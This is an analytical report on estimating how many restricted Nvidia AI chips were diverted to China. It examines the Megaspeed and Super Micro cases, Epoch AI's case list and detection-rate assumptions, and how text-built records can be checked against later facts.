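Data-centre power capacity can be used to roughly check chip counts. Bain Capital's data-centre business, BDC, had earmarked 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed but later gave it all to another tenant, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). At 1.25 kilowatts a chip, the rate for the Bright Ridge servers, that would run about 55,000 chips, not counting power for cooling. Running all 136,000 would take 170 megawatts, so Megaspeed would have needed a lot of space elsewhere. The change of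 tenant also makes the 2025 count harder to repeat, because any servers in those buildings presumably had to move.

In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had also checked warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips they held. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one", according to Grunewald. This may be true, but it would be much easier to believe with a list of the warehouses and the number of chips in each.

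It is also unclear how the GB300s got to Malaysia. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirm that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The US$787 million import came five months later. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but the Malaysian records list far more than that. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed also bought from the server builder Aivres, so a ban on Nvidia's sales may not have stopped orders already placed with other companies.

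Megaspeed denies smuggling and says it complies with US export controls. In November 2026, it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A published census with serial numbers could be better evidence than anything in the customs records, especially if an independent party checked it.

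The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The department did not say in the rule that any diversion took place, and no charges against Megaspeed had been reported by then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law. Singapore had earlier questioned Huang but found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

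The import records are strong evidence that Megaspeed received a very large number of chips. The gap justified an investigation, but it is weak evidence that 50,000 chips went to China, because neither the customs data nor Nvidia's count shows any of them there. Epoch AI's estimate of national smuggling sensibly allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

### Tracing owners

A company register typically lists a firm's registration number, address and directors, and often its shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, the analyst looks up that company too, and continues until reaching a person, a government or a closed register. In one easy case, C4ADS looked up Unigroup Guoxin, which was not an authorised Nvidia distributor but had won a contract to supply four A100s to a Chinese state institute. Corporate records indicated that it was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked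 technology conglomerate.

Megaspeed's ownership is harder to trace. It began as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. Five months after the October 2022 chip controls, 7Road sold it to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023, Megaspeed was sold again, to a Singapore shell company whose owner, Tan Yong Pong, was Megaspeed's chief executive by late 2025. Four days after that sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner, according to Thairath Online.

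Grunewald explains that renting chips abroad to Chinese customers was generally legal at the time, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. If Megaspeed were really a Chinese company, its purchases could have broken the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that its owners run it entirely from outside China. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Both could be right, because a shareholder list only partly shows who controls a company. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office, they found two employees and learned that most of its directors were based in China. According to Grunewald, Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. A lender with such collateral can have a lot of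 influence over a company without owning shares in it.

The loan might also help explain how Megaspeed could afford its purchases. It had US$5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and its imports through November 2025 were worth about 800 times that. Accounts like these are useful, but a new shell company may not have filed any, and many countries exempt small private companies from publishing them.

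Nominees are a more serious obstacle. A nominee holds shares on someone else's behalf, so an analyst can follow the register correctly and still identify the wrong owner. Singapore tightened its disclosure rules in 2022, but its register of nominee shareholders is not public, according to the Lowy Institute.

Shared names can also suggest links that don't exist. Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, for example, are not related. The founder named Huang Le may be the executive known in English as Alice Huang, but the surname is so common that checking this requires an identity number or a date of birth. "Etron" is also the name of a Taiwanese memory-chip company, so a program that matched firms on that word could connect the Vietnamese shipments to the wrong group. Unnamed companies are easy to confuse too. Epoch AI cautions that Megaspeed appears to be different from "Company-1", the Southeast Asian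 buyer in an American indictment of people linked to Super Micro.

Other links cannot be found from company names alone. The new Entity List entries include MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. The rule does not name a parent for Apex, but news reports identify it as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. The rule also gives "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies, which would help someone searching older records. According to Bot Mutiny, the rule places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. The firm may be Indonesian with a Malaysian address, or there may be a mistake. Either way, a pipeline that inferred the country from the legal form would not match the official list.

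### Movement and final use

A tender notice usually names the organisation that wants the chips. A shipping record gives the route, and often the quantity and price, but the consignee may only be passing the goods on. C4ADS's 50 shipments are therefore weaker evidence of final use than its 56 university chips, even though the shipments were worth about eight times as much.

Shipping records also cover lawful imports far better than illegal exports. Megaspeed's declared imports alone were worth more than 340 times as much as the 50 onward shipments that C4ADS found in three years of data. Importing servers into Malaysia was legal, but anyone taking them on to China had reason not to name them in the records.

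Loan records can sometimes reveal the location of chips when shipping records don't, because a lender wants its collateral described precisely enough to claim it. Financing documents filed in China describe a rack of Nvidia GB300s as collateral for a US$14 million loan, and another record lists a GB200 server at the same Shanghai facility, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server builder named in the second record, says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence. Even if its paperwork was accurate, a customs database would have shown the wrong final country.

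Chinese financing filings can even identify who is using diverted chips. According to filings Grunewald describes, the AI developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. A search for technology companies would probably have missed both intermediaries. Moonshot disputes the filings, and a borrower could misdescribe its equipment or pledge servers it doesn't have. The next step would therefore be to locate the servers.

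## Court filings, press reports and estimates of the total

Tenders and customs records reveal individual purchases and shipments. To estimate the total number of chips diverted to China, researchers start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have made public, then allow for false allegations and undiscovered diversion. The research institute Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of this kind in April 2026. Its central figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 depends heavily on a guess about how much diversion stays hidden.

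### Epoch AI's case list

Epoch AI collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 about chips that had left lawful sales channels or were missing from where they should have been. It excluded attempts that had clearly failed. The list has 12 entries:

| Case | Main basis | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | US indictment | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | Press reports of an inventory gap | 50,000 | 111,000 |
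| Aperia | Singapore fraud case | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | Singapore fraud case | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike" | Press | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William" | Press | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | Press | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | US plea deal | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | US charges | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | US indictment | 400 | 126 |
| Shenzhen merchant | Press | 60 | 19 |
| College student | Press | 6 | 2 |
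| **Total (rounded by Epoch AI)** | | **157,000** | **282,000** |

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 89% of the computing power. The other ten cases total roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents, a third of which come from the Aperia case. The two large cases make up a larger share of the computing power than of the chips because Epoch AI assumes that many of their chips were B200s, a Blackwell model. Its figures are consistent with counting each B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

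Few of these numbers come from a document that counts chips. The entries for Aperia, Li Ming and Leslie Zhou all work out to exactly US$25,000 a chip, so Epoch AI apparently divided a reported sum of money by a standard price. For Megaspeed, it seems to have started instead from the 50,000 chips and valued them at about US$34,000 each, the average for the company's declared imports.

The entries for Aperia and Li Ming, US$250 million and US$140 million, add up to the US$390 million that CNAS reports for a single Singapore case, so they are probably parts of that case. Three people allegedly misrepresented the destination of servers that went to Malaysia. A fraud charge about the declared destination doesn't show that the servers reached China.

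The Hao Global entry is better supported. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company received more than US$50 million in wire transfers from China, but Epoch AI counted only the 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal, probably reached China.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that the three sent servers to "Company-1", a buyer in Southeast Asia that passed them on to customers in China, and that they deceived auditors about it.

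Servers worth US$2.5 billion went to Company-1 in this case, but those that prosecutors explicitly say reached China were worth US$510 million and moved in April and May 2025. At the price and mix of chips that Epoch AI's table implies, US$510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the entry in the table.

Epoch AI quotes prosecutors as saying that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most" of them went to China. It therefore goes beyond the US$510 million and assumes that servers worth between US$1.25 billion and US$2.5 billion arrived there. That range is reasonable if the prosecutors are right, but their claim about the whole US$2.5 billion is much less specific than the one about the US$510 million. A transfer record should keep the two sums in separate fields.

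Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). This makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, though a guilty plea to conspiracy does not necessarily establish how many servers arrived. Chang is a fugitive, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The trial was due to start in November 2026, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved it to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that might be relevant to the defence.

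On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who is also a fugitive. Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026) reports that Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used front companies to order servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, and coordinated shipments there. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) notes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Megaspeed is not a defendant.

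Software could easily mistake this news for a new case because the headlines mention three defendants. Two of the three had faced charges since March, and a superseding indictment replaces the earlier one, so a pipeline should update its existing record instead of adding another US$2.5 billion. It would also need help to match the companies, because the indictment refers to Super Micro only as a publicly traded American server manufacturer.

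Given the new charges, Epoch AI may also have counted some chips twice. It listed Megaspeed and Super Micro separately because press reports suggested that Megaspeed's servers came from Aivres and directly from Nvidia. If all the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites were part of the Super Micro case, the list's total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents. But servers that Shao's companies ordered may never have appeared in Megaspeed's import records, in which case no chips were counted twice. The indictment makes it more plausible that Megaspeed was involved in diversion, but it doesn't make the figure of 50,000 chips more certain.

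A cautious version of the list might leave out Megaspeed and count only the US$510 million from the Super Micro case, for a total of about 59,000 H100-equivalents.

### Cases missing from the list

US authorities arrested Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026 over more than US$300 million of servers allegedly diverted to China. According to the indictment, as reported by Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, EarthMade received more than US$176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about US$7.6 million, or roughly US$280,000 each.

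With eight chips in each server, that comes to about US$35,000 a chip. If all US$300 million went on H100 servers at that price, it would have bought about 8,500 chips, which would make EarthMade the fourth-largest case in the table. But according to *5G CATS*, the servers also contained A100s and two of Nvidia's graphics cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, so the actual number of chips could be quite different. The dates also need checking, because Kovar describes a scheme that ran from 2023 to 2024 and the RTX 5090 did not go on sale until January 2025.

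The alleged EarthMade shipments took place well within the period that Epoch AI's estimate covers, but the case became public five months after the estimate was published. In the ALX Solutions case, prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. Investigators presumably already know about some of the diversion that looks undetected today. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the US government's hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment that made the allegations public.

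Outsiders would have had few ways to find EarthMade sooner using public text. Two shipping companies paying US$176 million to a server dealer would interest any investigator, but such payments appear in bank records, which outsiders can't read or buy.

Epoch AI's list also leaves out an American case against three people. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide whether to bring formal charges.

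### From the list to a total

Epoch AI makes two separate estimates. One starts from chips diverted from lawful channels abroad, and the other from chips offered for resale inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Each estimate uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates a total. The spread of the totals gives the range.

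The diversion estimate has this form:

*total = computing power in the listed cases that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate*

Epoch AI first discounts each case separately. Besides the range for Super Micro, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated allegations, treating the reports as 80% accurate, with a 90% range of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divides by the *detection rate*, the share of diverted chips that becomes publicly known. Its median is about 25%, so this step multiplies the total by about four.

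In a rough calculation with middle values, three-quarters of the Super Micro entry is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of the Megaspeed entry is about 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000. The sum is 191,000, which the haircut reduces to 153,000. Dividing by 24.5% gives about 620,000. Epoch AI's median for the diversion side is 530,000, so it must discount some cases more heavily than this.

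Megaspeed's inventory gap, which may have an innocent explanation, contributes about 180,000 to the rough total of 620,000. This is more than the whole Super Micro case adds to the list, because the model assumes that roughly three chips go undetected for every one detected.

Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it uses CNAS's ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. For 2025, it widens the range for sellers to between 20 and 200 because journalists published fewer counts that year.

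It also raises the upper limit on sales to 40,000 chips a year for the months in 2025 when the H20 was banned. The Financial Times had reported that a single reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost US$400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI assumes a price of roughly US$42,000 a chip for those sales, which implies about 9,600 chips in a quarter, or 38,000 a year, so the higher limit makes sense.

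Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of using a reseller. Epoch AI assumes that resellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips (90% range 57% to 96%) and scales up its estimate to include the rest.

| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

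Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by averaging pairs of random draws from the two simulations, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which raises the median when the draws are averaged.

Averaging also narrows the range. This is justified if each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same quantity and their errors are largely independent. If one of the two methods is wrong, the range should be closer to the wide ranges of the separate estimates, since nobody knows which method to discard.

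The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. This is a little too confident, because the bottom of its combined range is 290,000 and the diversion simulation alone would imply perhaps a one in five chance of a total below 300,000.

### What the detection rate does to the answer

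Epoch AI gives a 90% range for the detection rate of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The simulation probably uses the narrower range, because the note's median of 24.5% fits a lognormal distribution with that range. Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution for the number of sellers. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of its 90% range, so 10% to 60% gives √(0.10 × 0.60), or about 24.5%, while 10% to 80% would give about 28%.

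Multiplying the diversion median of 530,000 by 24.5% gives about 130,000 H100-equivalents. This is roughly how much detected computing power remains after all the discounts. Keeping it fixed and changing only the detection rate gives these results:

| Detection rate | Diversion estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 33% | 390,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

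The estimate varies eightfold, although every row uses the same evidence about actual cases. At 60% or 80%, it is lower than the 282,000 on the original list, because the discounts for doubtful cases outweigh the allowance for undetected ones.

The combined estimate changes less because the resale estimate doesn't use the detection rate. Epoch AI does not state the weights, but averaging the two medians with a 60% weight on diversion would give about 380,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.1 million at 10%.

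In a note, Epoch AI bases its detection rate on evidence that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud comes to light. It considers financial fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling, and argues that one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. The Super Micro and ALX cases fit that argument well. But nobody has measured a detection rate for chip diversion, and it could be lower than for tax evasion or fraud. A tax office receives a return from every taxpayer and can demand the records behind it, whereas the US government has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to CNAS.

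The analogies also don't show how long detection takes. A detection rate of 25% could mean that a quarter of diverted chips are publicly known now, or that a quarter eventually will be. Because the trade grew quickly in 2025, the share known by April 2026 should be well below the eventual share. Epoch AI divides the cases known so far by the detection rate, so the rate it needs is the share known so far.

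For the same reason, an analyst can't just add EarthMade to the list and rerun the model. With the detection rate unchanged, the 8,500 chips would raise the diversion estimate by about 28,000. But the original estimate already included undetected cases like this one. An old case that comes to light should raise the detection rate, but it should raise the total only if such cases turn up more often than the model predicted.

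A rate based on the number of cases may also not apply to the number of chips, since large schemes may be easier to discover than small ones.

### Three estimates with shared inputs

In October 2023, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote that a concerted smuggling effort would have a 50% chance of exceeding 12,500 chips in 2024. In their June 2025 estimate for CNAS, the median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, which is 11 times as high.

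Most of the new estimate is based on a count of sellers. In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers in China who openly advertised restricted Nvidia chips, and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of online marketplaces. They assumed the true number could be half or double that. Some sellers may have no chips or run several shops, and some of the biggest may not advertise.

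The number of chips per seller is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist report that press accounts suggest an average of about 200 a year, at which rate 70 sellers would have sold only 14,000 chips. But they use 200 as roughly the bottom of a range that extends to 12,000, because reporters also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 1,560, and 75 sellers at that rate would sell 118,000. It is sensible to allow for very large sellers, since a few of them could account for most of the trade. Still, most of the difference between 14,000 and 140,000 comes from how Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from a handful of large orders.

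The online listings are weaker evidence for the estimate than their total suggests. CNAS found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Multiplying these averages by all the listings gives 98,400, which must be the source of the "around 100,000 H100s" in the brief. This total assumes that sellers who didn't state their stock had as much, on average, as those who did.

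The other route in CNAS's model was diversion through cloud companies. CNAS assumed that one to ten companies each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40% to 99% of them. But it gave only a 20% chance that this was happening alongside the smaller trade in 2024, because press reports concentrated on small sellers. Less than a year later, two bulk buyers in Southeast Asia accounted for almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list. The trade may have changed in 2025, or journalists in 2024 may have described the part that was easiest to see.

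The ChinaTalk estimate comes from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, which covers Chinese technology and politics. Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it through 2025. Epoch AI dates the estimate to April 2025, so most of its figure for that year would have been a forecast.

| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
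| Both years, chips | 378,000 (combined by Epoch AI) | 466,000 |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Epoch AI describes the estimates as fairly close, especially in the number of chips. They differ more in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes newer chip models, with Blackwell chips making up about half of the 2025 total.

This agreement is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk's figure starts from CNAS's, so the two would agree even if both were wrong. Epoch AI's resale estimate for 2024 uses CNAS's numbers for sellers and for chips per seller. The diversion list also shares some evidence with CNAS's estimate, since the orders of about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips that set the upper end of CNAS's range seem to be the Leslie Zhou, "William" and "Mike" entries. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also gave Epoch AI feedback on its draft, which probably improved it but doesn't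 make it more independent.

The diversion side is the most independent part, because the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations became public after CNAS had made its estimate. The diversion side gives 530,000 H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 452,000. But the match depends on the detection rate, which Epoch AI had to base on rates for tax evasion and fraud. A rate of 10% would have given 1.3 million, and a rate of 60% would have given 220,000.

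Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2024 add no evidence beyond its annual total, which it divided between the quarters according to Nvidia's H100 production three months earlier. The rise through the year reflects that production rather than any observed increase in smuggling.

### The source of "over 450,000" chips

Estimates like these soon circulate without their ranges or units. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview CSET published in October 2026, Tavenner (2026) cites "one estimate" that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but she does not identify it.

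Two estimates are close enough to be the source of the interview's "over 450,000" chips. Epoch AI's median for those two years is 466,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's cumulative median is 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is the more likely source, because its estimate counts chips and covers exactly those years, and because the interview later mentions Epoch AI and CNAS but not ChinaTalk. If the figure came from ChinaTalk, the unit "chips" is wrong, and the matching number of chips would be about 378,000. "Over 450,000" also leaves out the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate, which has a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million chips.

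In the same interview, the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise describes the schemes exposed by indictments and journalists as a minimum for the total. Epoch AI rightly rejects that reading of its own list, which it calls neither a ceiling nor a floor. The list includes the US$2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, although prosecutors have explicitly placed only US$510 million worth in China, and 50,000 Megaspeed chips that may have been sitting in a warehouse. Feldgoise says, more convincingly, that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. The true total is twice what investigators have found if 50% is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is.

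## Checks of text-built records against later facts

Nobody can directly count hidden diversion, but researchers can check existing records. *Ground-truthing* means checking a record through site visits, officials or documents independent of the original text. Researchers have done this for Chinese loans and grants, whose parties also publish little. They could not check four in ten records, but most of the rest were right about the basic facts.

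### Site visits in Uganda and South Africa

AidData calls its method Tracking Underreported Financial Flows, or TUFF. Staff use news, official documents, embassy web pages and academic case studies. They give each project a status, from "pledged" to "completed". By December 2013, its African database held 1,957 projects worth about US$83.3 billion. In the first version, 47% of the records relied on a single source.

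*'Ground-truthing' Chinese development finance in Africa* (Muchapondwa, Nielson and colleagues, 2014) tested 100 of these records. In late 2013, interviewers (19 in Uganda and four in South Africa) read the sources for each project, contacted officials and project staff, and asked about dates, money and status. Where they could, they visited the site and took photographs.

| | Uganda | South Africa | Total |
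|---|---|---|---|
| Projects in the database | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Projects the team could check | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Records wrong or out of date in at least one field | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| Projects with visual evidence | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| New projects found | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The count of 18 faulty records overstates the problem. Each record had 36 fields, and the team classed a record as faulty if any field had a discrepancy, even if the project had only progressed since the last news report. Most corrections concerned dates, status or contact details. The changes to amounts in Uganda came to US$26.8 million, or 2.7% of AidData's total for the country.

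Individual amounts could be much less accurate. Uganda's new foreign ministry building cost US$14.2 million, about three times the figure in the database, while AidData had overstated the cost of the new presidential offices by US$7 million. Errors like these matter little for a national total, but they matter more to a chip investigator, who usually wants to know about one particular deal.

The figure of 60 checked projects also overstates how thorough the checking was, because the team relied on what people said for most of them. The team obtained visual evidence for only 18, one of which was not in the database. Muchapondwa and colleagues don't report finding any invented project. But if 17 randomly chosen records all turned out to be real, up to about 16% of the database could still plausibly be false.

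The projects they could check were not a random sample either. Checks worked best for recent, local projects that were in visible sectors and had a named contact. Many other records described debt relief or agreements between governments, which left no site to visit, and some officials were unwilling to talk. Checks also tended to add more information to records that already had several sources. If a similar pattern holds for chips, the leads with the least evidence would be the hardest to check.

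The exercise provides little evidence about recall, because the interviewers started from projects that AidData already knew about. They did find 51 agreements between China and South Africa that the database lacked, through government websites and officials. Muchapondwa and colleagues estimated that similar fieldwork for all the African projects from 2000 to 2011 would cost nearly US$700,000, or about US$400 a record. AidData has since revised its method, so the error rates from 2013 may no longer apply. *Tracking Chinese Development Finance* (Custer, Dreher and Elston, 2021) describes a 2021 version of the method.

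AidData and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, later used these finance records to study China's AI exports. Bouey, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *China’s AI Exports Database (CAIED)*, identified 155 projects from 2000 to 2017, worth US$4.5 billion, that used AI or provided infrastructure for it. They counted 65 recipient countries, but Solomon (2023), in *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China’s AI exports*, gives 51. The database covers technology that China financed abroad, such as data centres and facial recognition, so it can't be used to find chips entering China. The African site visits also did not test whether projects were correctly classified as involving AI, which a record can get wrong even when it is right about the loan.

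### How SIPRI tracks arms

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has worked from open sources for longer. Its database lists international transfers of major weapons, such as aircraft, ships and missiles, since 1950. Staff compile it from newspapers, specialist journals, company publications and government documents. These sources often conflict, so staff make cautious estimates and mark uncertain numbers and dates in the published register. They also revise old entries when better information appears, and advise users to download the data again instead of combining editions.

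SIPRI gives each type of weapon a value based on known production costs and counts the weapons delivered, much as H100-equivalents put different chips on one scale. It doesn't add up contract prices, which are often secret or cover more than the weapons.

Chip researchers could copy most of this, but they would have less to check their records against. Many governments report their arms imports and exports to a United Nations register. A new warship or fighter aircraft is also likely to appear in photographs, while a smuggled server can stay inside a locked building for its whole working life.

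### Did text come before enforcement?

Official action is the main independent check for chips. The table below gives the dates for Super Micro, Megaspeed and three smaller American cases. "None known" means that no published account identifies an earlier trace, although one may exist in an unsearched database.

| Case | Start of alleged activity | First trace in public text | First major press report | First official action |
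|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | By April 2025 | None known | None known before the charges | Charges, March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Not public | Ownership changes, 2023; customs records, by June 2024 | October 2025 | US investigation, 2024; officially confirmed November 2026 |
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | None known | None known before the charges | Charges, August 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 2023 | None known | None known before the announcement | Announcement, December 2025 |
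| EarthMade | 2023 | None known | None known before the arrest | Arrest, October 2026 |

The public Chinese tenders that Reuters reviewed in April 2024 hinted at a problem, since they included Super Micro servers with restricted chips. But they contained no sign of the Southeast Asian buyer in the indictment.

Megaspeed left more traces. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* (2026) reports that it signed a rental agreement with a unit of Alibaba in January 2024 and that its subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips in June. By late 2024, a careful reader of company registers and customs data could have noticed a young firm with past ties to China buying large numbers of servers. That would have been a good reason to look further, but a lawful cloud business renting to Chinese customers would have looked the same.

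US investigators had noticed Megaspeed by then, after "proactive monitoring" turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, a month before the inspection in Singapore. Super Micro says that in February 2025 it blocked Megaspeed from doing business with it, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

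The New York Times published its investigation of Megaspeed in October 2025, at least nine months after the US government began its own. The two departments publicly described the government's investigation about 13 months after the article.

Whether the press influenced Nvidia depends on when Nvidia acted, which is disputed. Its "no sell" listing officially dates from June 2025, before the article. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) refers to a halt in October 2025, the month of the article. These may have been two separate measures, but the official statement is the better source for the June listing.

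The closest match between public text and a later public accusation came in late 2026. Bloomberg used filings with Chinese regulators to report that companies linked to Megaspeed and Alice Huang had installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai. The Business Times adds that a 2024 Megaspeed investor presentation used an image of that Shanghai project to depict the company's largest data centre. The image alone is weak evidence, since companies reuse artists' drawings, but the filings concern actual hardware. On 8 December, prosecutors alleged that Shuwei Shao had coordinated shipments to China for Megaspeed and its customers. The charges make Bloomberg's account more believable but don't establish that the same servers were involved.

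There is no public evidence that text published by outsiders started the investigation in any of the five cases. In Tavenner's interview, CSET's Jacob Feldgoise says BIS finds diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Some of that trade data may be the same customs records that journalists buy. Agencies also seldom explain how a case began, so public text may have contributed more than these dates suggest.

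### The leads nobody hears about again

Judging text-based methods by confirmed cases makes them look better than they are, because false leads go unreported. Suppose that in late 2024 someone had searched for new Southeast Asian cloud companies with Chinese links and large chip imports, and found 20, including Megaspeed. That search would look prescient today even if the other 19 were honest businesses, which would make it wrong about 95% of the companies it found.

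A lead can be correct even if no prosecution has followed. ALX Solutions had allegedly been exporting for almost three years before prosecutors brought charges. An investigation can also stop for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, summarises a New York Times report that this happened in the Megaspeed case, which the Justice Department later took up as a criminal investigation.

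Most published leads have been neither confirmed nor disproved. In August 2024, a C4ADS announcement described, without naming, a Vietnamese company that seemed to import restricted servers and sent similar hardware to Beijing. Its readers cannot find out whether the authorities followed up or whether the company had a good explanation.

A fair test would record the software's flags before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could list every company flagged, with the date and the evidence, and deposit the list with a third party. They would also include similar companies that the software had not flagged. After three or four years, they would sort the cases in both groups into confirmed, disproved and unresolved. If diversion turned up equally often in both groups, the flags would be of no use in detecting it, even if they included many famous cases. Nobody appears to have published such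 a test for chips.

### Jensen Huang's change of position

Nvidia's account has changed as cases have become public. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

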